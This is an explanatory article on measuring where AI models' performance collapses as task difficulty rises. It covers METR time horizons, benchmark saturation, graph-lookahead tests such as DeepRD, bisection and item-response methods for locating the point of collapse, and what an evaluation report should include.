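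The 50% horizons are more reliable but still imprecise, especially for strong models that solve most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in its fitting method had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

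The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most such changes to the tasks and to chance variation between runs. The larger set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

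Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects individual time horizons more than the overall trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

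A horizon measured on software tasks is also a poor guide to other work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. In some fields, the time a task takes a human barely predicts whether a model will succeed. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for more than half the models, doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. In such a field, a curve plotted against human time would be nearly flat, even if performance dropped sharply along some other measure of difficulty.

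METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, though it accepts that some tasks aren't worth automating unless the success rate is at least 98%. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Almost all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% were impossible because of errors in their instructions or grading, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

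## How can a near-perfect benchmark score precede failure in use?

A model can score almost perfectly on a benchmark and still fail often in use if the benchmark has a smaller share of difficult tasks than the real work does. Suppose a system succeeds on 99% of tasks below some threshold of difficulty and on 5% of tasks above it. If 1% of a benchmark's items lie above the threshold, the system scores

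0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 5% = 98.1%

If 15% of the real tasks lie above it, the success rate in use is

0.85 × 99% + 0.15 × 5% = 84.9%

The system is the same in both cases, but it fails about eight times as often in use as on the benchmark.

| Share of tasks above the threshold | Success rate | Failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 10 |
| 1% | 98.1% | 19 |
| 5% | 94.3% | 57 |
| 15% | 84.9% | 151 |
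| 30% | 70.8% | 292 |

The benchmark can also rank the wrong system higher. A rival that succeeds on 97% of tasks at every level of difficulty would score lower on this benchmark, 97% to 98.1%, but succeed more often in use, 97% to 84.9%. The rival is the better choice when more than about 2.1% of real tasks lie above the threshold.

A benchmark score limits the failure rate in use only if the benchmark covers every level of difficulty that occurs there. Let *w*(*d*) be the share of benchmark items at difficulty *d*, *v*(*d*) the share of real tasks, and *F*(*d*) the system's failure rate at that difficulty. Then

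failure rate in use = Σ v(d) · F(d) ≤ R × (failure rate on the benchmark)

where *R* is the largest value of *v*(*d*)/*w*(*d*). In the example, *R* is 15, because tasks above the threshold are 15 times as common in use as on the benchmark. A benchmark failure rate of 1.94% therefore guarantees only that the system will fail on at most 29% of real tasks. If the benchmark has no items at all at some difficulty that occurs in use, *R* is infinite and the score guarantees nothing.

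Small benchmarks can miss the difficult tasks by chance. If 1% of the available questions lie above the threshold, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

Many popular benchmarks no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and judged nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to tell apart reliably and near the highest score anyone had achieved. Two models with very different collapse points can look equally good on such a benchmark. The figure of nearly half depends on a debatable choice. To stop a few huge benchmarks from distorting the results, the researchers treated a benchmark with 10,000 items as if it had 100. When they used the full number of items, the benchmarks' ranking changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks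 stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

### A score of 99% on "hard" graphs

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, give a real example of a high score that came from easy problems. They used NLGraph, a 2023 benchmark of questions about graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links. The model receives a list of links and has to say whether a route exists between two nodes. In the original tests on the 7,770 graphs of the hard category, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 got 83% right with the best prompting method. Rameshkumar and colleagues made the task stricter by asking for the whole route, and DeepSeek-R1 still scored 96% and o3-mini 99%. Two non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, scored 79% and 75%.

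These graphs are hard only in that they have many nodes. A better measure of difficulty is lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to find the right next step. Breadth-first search examines every node one link from the start, then every node two links away, and so on. Suppose the links are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. The first round finds nodes 3 and 4 but doesn't show which one leads to 6. The second round reaches 6 through 3, so the right first step is to 3 and the lookahead is two.

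Lookahead can't exceed the length of the route. In a random graph with *N* nodes, where each possible link exists with probability *p*, the average shortest route has a length of about

(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 0.5

The hard graphs in NLGraph have at least 26 nodes and a link probability of at least 0.3, so the shortest route between two nodes averages at most about 1.8 links. Adding nodes at the same density shortens the routes slightly, to an average of about 1.7 links in a graph with 100 nodes. The benchmark therefore contains almost no evidence about problems with a large lookahead, however many graphs it has.

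To test larger lookaheads, Rameshkumar and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, or DeepRD. Its 2,220 problems have lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches leading from the starting node, with ten problems for each combination. Only one route leads to the goal, and the wrong branches are about as long as the right one, so a solver can't spot a dead end early. An answer counts as correct only if the whole route is right.

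Every model's accuracy fell abruptly to zero, generally at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. The reasoning models reached larger lookaheads than the others before failing. The researchers could afford to test OpenAI's full o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it got 10% of the two-branch problems right and none of the rest.

### Why did the models lose their way?

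Increasing the lookahead also lengthens the prompt. With two branches, a lookahead of 100 requires at least 201 nodes, and with 16 branches it requires at least 1,601. The models could therefore have failed because they had more links to read, not because they had to search further ahead.

A test with chain graphs helps separate these explanations. A chain has no branches, so its lookahead is always 1 and the solver only has to keep finding the next link. The models did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches, which suggests searching adds to the difficulty. But their accuracy still dropped quickly on very long chains, the longest of which had a depth of 1,536.

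When the researchers listed a chain's links in route order, so that the models didn't have to search a shuffled list for each one, they were all nearly perfect, even on very long routes. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models were limited by their reasoning. The results also fit a narrower explanation, which is that the models occasionally fail to find a link in a shuffled list, and a long route needs hundreds of these lookups.

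After the dispute over token limits in the Apple study, it was important to check whether the models had run out of tokens. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked the recorded stop reason for every response. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o sometimes reached their length limits, but R1 and o3-mini rarely did. Token use also tended to fall at the largest lookaheads, whereas truncation would have kept it close to the limit. The reasoning models' answers included links from the very beginning of the prompt, so the software probably hadn't cut off the input either. In a few cases, mostly at the largest size, the service rejected the request as too long, and the researchers didn't count these as errors.

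They also read 40 of R1's reasoning records for problems with lookaheads of at least 300. In 20 of these, R1 wrongly concluded that there was no route. Of those 20, it missed a necessary link partway along in 15, missed one of the links from the starting node in five, and invented a link in two. In the other 20, R1 gave a wrong route. It invented a link in 16 of them and missed one partway along in 13, making both mistakes in 11.

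After overlooking a link, R1 usually followed the wrong branch correctly, and its later steps were consistent with one another. Someone who checked only the last part of its reasoning might find nothing wrong.

### How common are problems this difficult?

The same graphs can also be written as logic problems, with each link replaced by a sentence such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf." Rameshkumar and colleagues asked only for the next step of the proof, which should be easier than giving a whole route, but the reasoning models collapsed at smaller lookaheads, about 16 to 32.

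Accuracy didn't fall to zero on problems with few branches, because guessing is right half the time with two branches and a quarter of the time with four. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy of all the models, but its answers averaged under ten tokens, and the researchers suspect that it was mostly guessing. A comparison of average scores would still have ranked it first.

To estimate how often such difficult problems occur, they measured the lookahead between pairs of nodes in several large collections of real data. A lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile both in ogbl-wikikg2, a large knowledge graph (a network of facts about people, places and things), and in a pool of 24 other graph datasets. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the 50th percentile was 16 and the 75th was 32.

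On these figures, only about 1% of the graph questions lie beyond the start of the collapse, much as in the opening example's benchmark. About half of the proofs lie beyond the start, and about a quarter lie beyond the end. The 2025 reasoning models would therefore have looked reliable on ordinary questions about the knowledge graph but unreliable on textbook proofs.

The percentiles are only a rough guide to real work, however, because they weight every pair of nodes equally, and people don't ask about pairs at random. One of the researchers' examples is the question of how many asteroids were found between two named asteroids, which takes 177 steps through a knowledge graph to answer but which few people would ask. The figures for proofs have a more serious weakness, because they use the number of lines in a proof as a substitute for its lookahead. A hundred-line proof can have a low lookahead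 if each next step is obvious, just as a long chain always has a lookahead of 1.

A test on the proofs themselves partly makes up for this. The researchers took short, medium and long proofs from NaturalProofs and put a small error in one line of each, for example by reversing an inequality. The models had to say whether the proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. Their accuracy again fell abruptly on longer proofs. They also did worse on longer proofs without an added error, partly because NaturalProofs contains mistakes and garbled text.

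### Do newer models still fail on larger graphs?

AI systems have since contributed to much harder mathematics than these tests contain. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. In formal verification, a computer checks every step of a proof, so an AI system that works with a proof checker can find and repair a bad step. The models in the DeepRD tests instead had to get everything right in a single answer.

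Newer models still lose accuracy as graph problems grow. *GraphNIAH* (October 2026) is a benchmark that uses long inputs containing real-world graphs. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy declined gradually, from 75% at a depth of 8 to 54% at a depth of 32. GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen3.5 models fell sooner, from 63–66% at a depth of 4 to 39–48% at a depth of 8, and then levelled off at 34–42%.

Scores on one of the benchmark's tasks fell much more sharply as the component, the connected part of the graph that the question concerns, grew larger. Only four models could do the task at all, and making the questions deeper had no consistent effect on them. When the component's size grew from 100 to 250, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 79% to 25%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash fell to 5% or less. A tester who varied only the depth would have missed this drop.

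Component size had a much weaker effect on the tasks about whether one node could be reached from another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the yes-or-no version dropped from 87% to 64%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't get worse. In the multiple-choice version, size made no consistent difference. A buyer who saw only the yes-or-no results might conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle larger graphs, and then find it almost useless for a different question about the same graphs.

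These results don't show where the DeepRD collapse point would be for a late-2026 model, since depth in *GraphNIAH* isn't the same as lookahead. Real reasoning data contains too few problems with a very large lookahead, so *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trains models on a modified version of DeepRD. A benchmark made from ordinary questions will have the same shortage unless its makers add difficult ones.

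### Right once or right every time

A high score can also mislead when the tasks in use are no harder than those on the benchmark. Benchmarks usually count how often a single answer is right, but an automated process may need every answer to be right, including when someone words the request a little differently.

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers gave models repeated attempts.

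The five best of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When they had to be right consistently across attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, and their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. These five succeeded at least once in every family, so they seem to have had the necessary abilities but used them unreliably. Weaker models did far worse. Across all 18, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

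Independent mistakes would explain part of this gap, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

The benchmark is a collection of known weak spots, so its results don't mean that leading models fail one easy task in seven. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts, and they looked for failures that people would find surprising. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an assistant that reads photographs of damaged goods would meet such errors far more often than one that summarises emails. More reasoning time also helped much less with pictures than with text.

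### Switching to a smaller model

A company can also cross the threshold by switching to a cheaper model, because the same tasks may be beyond the point where the new model collapses.

*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks in which an agent must correctly use something it received earlier from a web service, such as a download link that expires after a few seconds and stops working if a single character changes. Each model attempted each of the 33 tasks three times, and a program checked whether the agent had met every condition.

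| Family | Success rate by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 billion: 0%; 9 billion: 56.6%; 27 billion: 64.6%; 397 billion: 70.7% |
| Ministral 3 | 3 billion: 6.1%; 8 billion: 19.2%; 14 billion: 28.3% |
| Gemma 4 | E2B: 7.1%; E4B: 17.1%; 26 billion: 38.4%; 31 billion: 37.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 to 32 billion: 0%; 72 billion: 23.2% |

Replacing the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model with the 9-billion one lowers the success rate by eight percentage points. With the 4-billion model the rate falls to zero, although the first step could reasonably suggest another loss of about eight points. The Ministral and Gemma models changed more gradually. Wang and colleagues describe Qwen 2.5 as gradual too, but its score stays at zero up to 32 billion parameters and reaches 23.2% at 72 billion, which looks more like a late jump.

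The 4-billion-parameter model could call its tools correctly, but it failed because it gave up after one or two unsuccessful attempts, before reaching the part of the task that tests whether it can keep a link intact or use it in time. The 9-billion-parameter model tried other methods and waited when a service was down for maintenance. A short trial in which every request worked the first time might not have revealed this difference.

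An average over several kinds of job would hide much of the loss. If a tenth of a company's jobs are of this kind and both models complete 95% of the others, switching from the 9-billion-parameter model to the 4-billion one lowers the overall success rate only from 91.2% to 85.5%.

Updating to a newer model in the same family can also reduce performance. GPT-5 passed 70.7% of attempts, GPT-5.1 passed 48.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 74.8%. According to Wang and colleagues, all three share the same original training and differ only in what OpenAI did afterwards. Most of GPT-5.1's extra failures involved altering or leaving out information it had to pass on exactly. On a task that required waiting before retrying, GPT-4o averaged 0.80 out of 1 and the newer GPT-5 scored zero.

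The drop for GPT-5.1 is less certain than the one for Qwen. When a model repeated a task, all its runs gave the same result 86.6% of the time, so the 99 attempts per model provide little more information than 33 would. That could make a difference of 22 percentage points look more precise than it is, but it can't plausibly explain a gap between zero and 56.6%. The best result, 77.8%, came from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models.

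### Software that cuts off long inputs

The software around a model can cause performance to collapse suddenly even if the model itself makes no mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, cuts off tool inputs that exceed a length limit. In their example, a download link contains a 256-character code, but the tool accepts only 200 characters. The agent passes on the link, the software removes the end, and the web service rejects the request.

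The transition from success to failure here is one character wide. An agent tested only with shorter links could succeed every time, then fail on every longer link once a supplier starts issuing them. Wang and colleagues describe this as normal behaviour of deployed software and don't tie it to a particular incident. The agent may also be unable to see what went wrong, because the link in its own record is still complete.

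## How can an evaluator find the point of collapse before deployment?

An evaluator can often find the point of collapse with a few hundred runs if a single number sets the difficulty of the tasks and a program can check the answers. The search is simple, but choosing a number that tracks difficulty is much harder, and many real tasks have no obvious one.

### Preparing the tasks

The evaluator first chooses a difficulty parameter that varies in the intended use, such as the number of items on an invoice, then writes one program that generates new tasks at any chosen level and another that checks the answers. Because the tasks are new, a model can't succeed by having seen the questions in training. The checker should also confirm that each task has a solution, which would have caught the impossible River Crossing puzzles in the Apple study.

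The prompt, tools and token limit should match those in deployment, because each can move the collapse point. When Dai and Fan replaced the commas in their counting test with section signs, the counting limit fell to a third or less of its original value for five of 16 models, but changed by no more than 6% for three others. The testing software can also produce false failures. One provider returned error messages marked as successful responses, so a program that checked only the status code would have recorded them as empty answers from the model.

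An evaluator may also want to check that the service provides the model it advertises. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered models under Claude, GPT and Grok names. All eight Claude names they scanned had a counting limit of 460 to 480 and gave almost identical answers, although the real models' limits range from 92 to 622. The GPT and Grok names matched a single small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed that it used only two models for all these names.

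### Searching for the fall

Suppose the difficulty parameter ranges from 1 to 1,024. Testing every level 20 times would take 20,480 runs, but bisection takes only 200. The evaluator tests the middle level 20 times, then moves to the upper half of the range if more than half the runs succeed and to the lower half if they don't. Each repetition halves the range, so ten levels are enough.

Bisection works only if success keeps falling as the parameter rises, so an evaluator should first do a coarse sweep of the whole range. Testing every 128th level takes 160 runs. Bisection then searches a gap of only 128 levels, which takes seven tests instead of ten. The sweep uses more runs than it saves, but it can reveal that success recovers at higher levels.

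The range of difficulty levels has to suit the model. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that on the same set of logic problems, Qwen3-14B stayed above 90% at every level while Llama3-8B fell below 30% on the harder levels. *XLGoBench* (2026) includes easier levels of some puzzles for a smaller Gemini model so its curve starts from 100%. The evaluator should also record how each run failed. At the middle levels of their puzzles, Utsho and colleagues found that models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them, lost track of the position or stopped early.

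Imagine a model that solves nearly everything at level 640 and almost nothing at level 768. Bisection between those levels ends near 700. The evaluator then spends 200 more runs on the two sides of the fall, and the model succeeds in 82 of 100 runs at level 685 and 18 of 100 at level 715. If the plateau is 100% and the floor is zero, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line on a logistic curve:

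ln(P / (1 − P)) = (m − d) / s

The left side is ln(82/18), or 1.52, at level 685, and −1.52 at level 715. It falls by 3.03 over 30 levels, so *s* is about 9.9. The collapse point *m* is 700, and the transition width is 2.8 times *s*, or about 27 levels. The 95% margins of error are about 4 levels for the collapse point and 7 for the width. The whole search took 500 runs.

Bisection can continue into the wrong half of the range. At a level where the model succeeds 70% of the time, there is a 5% chance that no more than half of 20 runs will succeed. Such levels lie within the drop in performance, so if the drop is narrow, the error has little effect on the estimate. If performance declines gradually, bisection may end many levels from the collapse point, and the extra runs on each side correct the estimate.

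The 50% rule also needs adjusting when the floor isn't zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options and a plateau of 100%, the halfway point is 62.5%. An evaluator who looked for 50% would place the collapse too high.

### Why one scan isn't enough

Dai and Fan searched for counting limits by asking each model one question at every length, starting from a single item. They then looked for the boundary that best divided the results into a range where the model succeeded more than half the time and a range where it succeeded less than half the time. They stopped once the success rate beyond the boundary was clearly below one half. Testing all the proprietary models cost about $200.

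The fitted boundary is a better estimate of the limit than the first wrong answer, which depends on how many lengths the evaluator tests. When Dai and Fan used only some of the lengths, the fitted boundary typically moved by one or two items, while the first wrong answer typically moved by four items, and by 12 on average.

This method finds where the success rate falls but not how wide the fall is, because it treats the fall as a single step. To measure the width, Dai and Fan scanned ten models five more times and combined the results. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 80% to 20% between 205 and 216 items. GPT-5.6 Sol's made the same drop between 93 and 134 items, a much wider range even though its limit is lower.

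The repeated scans also showed that the margin of error from one scan can be far too narrow. The first scan of Claude Sonnet 4.6 put its limit at 320, with a 95% interval of 315 to 320. Of the five later scans, three gave 370, one gave 407 and one gave 424. The interval reflected only how precisely the method could fit the record of the first scan. Differences between scans were usually smaller, but an evaluator who runs only one scan cannot tell how much the results vary.

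### Why levels near 50% are the most informative

A run at a level that the model almost always passes provides little information about where its limit is. For a logistic curve whose steepness is already known, the information that one run gives about the collapse point is proportional to

p(1 − p)

where *p* is the chance of success. The reason is that information equals the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of a single result. The slope and the variance are both proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so one factor of it remains. It is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. One run at the 50% level is therefore worth nearly three at the 90% level or 25 at the 99% level.

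Runs at exactly the 50% level, however, provide no information about the width, because steep and gentle curves with the same collapse point all pass through 50% there. If an evaluator can test only two levels, the best two for estimating both the collapse point and the width are those where the model succeeds about 82% and 18% of the time. This is why the extra runs in the example went to levels 685 and 715.

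Adaptive testing applies the same principle by choosing each question according to the answers so far, as some computerised exams do. It relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test items and test takers on one scale. The simplest is the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and β is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%, so the most informative next item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

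### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang, Yu and Zhang use this idea in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method they published in May 2026 in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. One of its tests measures how well models follow instructions. Each item combines one of 823 writing requests with up to three of 83 constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit. No single number sets the difficulty of a combination.

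The researchers therefore measured difficulty by giving 500 random combinations to nine reference models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. They planned to run each model 40 times on each item. To save work, they can start with 14 runs and do the other 26 only if at least one model both succeeds and fails on the item. A model with a 20% chance of success has only a 4.4% chance of failing all 14. This shortcut saves about a third of the runs in this category.

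They kept the 183 items on which at least one model succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time, and fitted the Rasch model to the results. The reference models' abilities ranged from −1.25 to 0.96. On an item with a difficulty of 0.96, the strongest model would succeed half the time and the weakest about 10% of the time.

A new model starts with five items from across the scale and then gets the items closest to its estimated ability, with 40 runs on each. Testing stops when three estimates in a row barely change. If the model falls outside the range of the reference models, a search program makes new items for it. The program tends to add constraints when an item is too easy and remove them when it is too hard. It keeps the items that the model passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt the new items, which places those items on the same scale.

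The method ranks models more reliably than it measures their exact ability. The adaptive test estimated the ability of one new model, Granite 4.1 8B, at 0.06, while the full set of 183 items gave 0.56. On an item with a difficulty of 0.56, those estimates imply a 38% and a 50% chance of success, respectively. Another new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, was estimated at 1.38 on the original items and 1.76 after the search added 49 items near its limit. The stated standard errors were about 0.03, so chance can't easily explain a change of 0.38. A more likely reason is that the items don't fit the scale perfectly.

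### Can a one-slope model reveal a cliff?

A Rasch model can't distinguish a steep fall from a gentle one, because it uses the same slope for every AI model and item. The predicted success rate always falls from 80% to 20% as difficulty rises by 2.8 units on the Rasch scale. If two AI models take the same items the same number of times, their estimated abilities depend only on how many runs they pass. The two imaginary models that tied at 50% on the ten-level test, one steep and one gentle, would therefore get the same ability score.

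More flexible versions allow a different slope for each item. Wang, Yu and Zhang tested this by hiding a tenth of the results and predicting them from the rest. For instruction following, separate slopes fitted the visible results better but predicted the hidden ones worse. Nine reference models may be too few to estimate a slope for every item. Even with more models, these slopes would describe the items, but a buyer needs to know how steeply one model fails.

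Running each item 40 times showed that the Rasch model's single slope was a poor fit, although it would have looked nearly perfect with one run per item. On the items found by the search, the predicted success rates were typically wrong by 16 to 29 percentage points, compared with about 8 from chance alone. To measure a cliff, an evaluator should therefore vary one difficulty parameter and fit a separate curve for each AI model.

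### What does a clean result prove?

A buyer usually needs a level at which the model almost never fails, which lies well below the collapse point. In the worked example, the fitted curve predicts 99% success at level 655. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes the curve stays logistic where there are few runs to check it. The evaluator should choose a somewhat lower level, such as 600, and test the model there directly.

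If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support the 1% limit from about 300 to about 470.

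The limit applies only to the levels and kinds of task the evaluator tested. If the 300 runs are spread evenly over ten levels, each level has only 30 runs, and the failure rate at any one level could be as high as 9.5%. The runs should also use different tasks, since repeating a task adds little evidence if the model tends to get the same result each time.

Above all, a clean result at one level doesn't show that a system will be reliable at the next. Even the steep model from the ten-level test has an 85% chance of completing 300 runs at level 4 without a failure. The operating range, the span of difficulty within which tests have shown a system to be reliable, should therefore end at the highest level where the system passed such a test.

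### When harder-looking problems are easier

All of this depends on the difficulty parameter, and a natural choice can be badly misleading, as a logic problem called 3-SAT shows. The solver must make each variable true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause names three conditions, at least one of which must hold. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a version in which the variables are dishes and the clauses are diners. A diner is satisfied if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike.

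Random 3-SAT problems are hardest at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where half of them have a solution. Problems with far fewer clauses are easier because many answers work, and so are those with far more, because contradictions are easy to find. Hazra and colleagues found the same pattern in language models on problems with up to ten variables. Accuracy was high in the easy regions and fell to about 10% in the hard one, although DeepSeek-R1 did much better than the other four models.

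Suppose an evaluator fixes the number of variables at ten and uses bisection to search between 10 and 110 clauses. The first test is at 60 clauses. If the model does well there, the search moves up to 85, never returns to the hard region around 43, and could finish without finding any collapse. A coarse sweep in steps of ten clauses would probably find the drop.

Good results on problems with many clauses may also overstate a model's ability. Almost none of those problems have a solution, so a model that always answered "no solution" would score nearly 100%. In an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy recovered once the number of clauses was well past the hardest point, while older and weaker models kept failing. It was also better at recognising that a problem had no solution. A better test would keep the ratio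 of clauses to variables near 4.27, increase the number of variables and include equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

For real work such as programming or research, evaluators often measure difficulty by how long a task takes a person, as in METR's time horizons. This measure applies to very different tasks, but an evaluator can't generate a new task that will take exactly three and a half hours. The evaluator therefore can't use bisection to find the point of collapse, and the estimate depends on which tasks are available.

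*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) shows how uncertain the estimate can be. Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing programs. The study compared AI results on 50 problems with the average of the five fastest human times for each. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 3.4 hours, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. Only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the strongest models' horizons, so the study had little evidence about performance beyond the point of collapse. The human times are also imprecise, because the site starts timing when it publishes a problem, not when someone starts working on it.

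The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. When Holmes and Schmitt assumed a constant hazard, they estimated GPT-5.4's horizon at 3.8 hours with the problems grouped into five bins and 5.0 hours with eight.

Human time also combines different kinds of difficulty. Among the problems GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time, doubling the human time raised the tokens it used per correct answer by only about 56%. Holmes and Schmitt suggest that people may spend much of their time writing code, which models do quickly. If so, two problems that each take a person two hours could differ greatly in difficulty for a model, depending on how much of that time the person spends finding the idea rather than coding it.

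### Rating what a task demands

An evaluator can rate how much of each ability a task requires instead of measuring time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for this, known as ADeLe, which cover demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with written descriptions and examples for every level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of a small human panel.

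A model then has a separate success curve for each scale, and its ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands on the same scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task requires level 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

Most questions make several demands at once, so a model might fail a logic question because it lacks the necessary knowledge. To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues leave out questions whose other demands are higher than the one they are measuring. For example, a question rated 3 for logic and 4 for knowledge doesn't count towards the logic curve at level 3. They rate the volume of a task separately, because ten simple additions, with credit only if all ten are right, are harder than one but don't require better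 mathematics.

The curves for the 15 models tested were steep on some scales, such as attention, and much flatter on others, such as knowledge of the social sciences. The ratings predicted success on individual questions from new benchmarks better than the other methods tested.

ADeLe can help identify which demand is likely to cause a collapse, but its scales are too coarse to locate the point of collapse precisely. Each scale has only six steps, and the highest combines everything from level 5 upwards. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, so much of the variation among today's models may lie within that top step. An evaluator could use the ratings to choose the most important demand and then build a more detailed test of it.

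### Varying several things at once

Many tasks can become harder in more than one way. A contract, for example, can be longer, contain more cross-references or have more exceptions. Testing every combination of two such parameters at ten levels each, with 20 runs per combination, takes 2,000 runs. With four parameters, it takes 200,000. Varying one parameter at a time takes far fewer runs but can miss failures that occur only in combination.

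In one experiment, Dai and Fan asked models to count while keeping track of a second task. Following a chain of links lowered Claude Sonnet 5's counting limit to 67% of its usual value in all five scans. Extra text of similar length with no chain to follow left the limit at 90% or more. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed no clear drop beyond the effect of the extra text, so the results for one model wouldn't have predicted those for the other.

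A reasonable compromise is to use bisection on one parameter at several fixed values of another. With ten levels of the first parameter, each search takes at most four tests. Repeating the search at five values of the second parameter takes about 400 runs and traces the boundary between success and failure. The evaluator can then add parameter combinations taken from real work. If a model always solves some tasks at a given level and always fails others, the parameters probably leave out something that affects performance.

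### What to report

A useful report gives the results at each level as well as the fitted numbers. For the model in the worked example, after a further 300 successful runs at level 600, it might look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Success by difficulty level | 300 of 300 at level 600; 82 of 100 at 685; 18 of 100 at 715; 0 of 20 at 768 |
| Collapse point | 700, with a margin of 4 levels |
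| Transition width | 27 levels, with a margin of 7 |
| Number of runs | 800 |
| Highest level tested | 1,024 |
| Highest level with a failure rate below 1% | 600, at 95% confidence |
| Expected difficulty of real use | 97% of past requests at or below level 600 |

The report should also name the exact model version and describe the prompt, tools and token limit.

The last row requires evidence about the work itself, which the evaluator can get by measuring the difficulty parameter for each request in a random sample of past requests. Clean results have the same limits here. If none of 300 sampled requests is above level 600, up to 1% of all requests could still be above it. The sample also covers only past use, and people may give a system harder tasks once it has handled the easy ones well.

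## Can a deployed system notice that it has passed its limit, or work around it?

A model past its collapse point often gives no sign of trouble. In the planning tests, Gemini 3 Pro usually returned an invalid plan on tasks that were too hard for it, while the classical planners returned nothing. A program can catch such failures if the answer is easy to check, as a plan is, but many answers can't be checked this way. For example, if a model's answer is that a logical formula has no solution, there is no proposed solution to test. The system then depends on the model declining to answer, or on other signs that the answer is probably wrong.

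### How often do models answer when they don't know?

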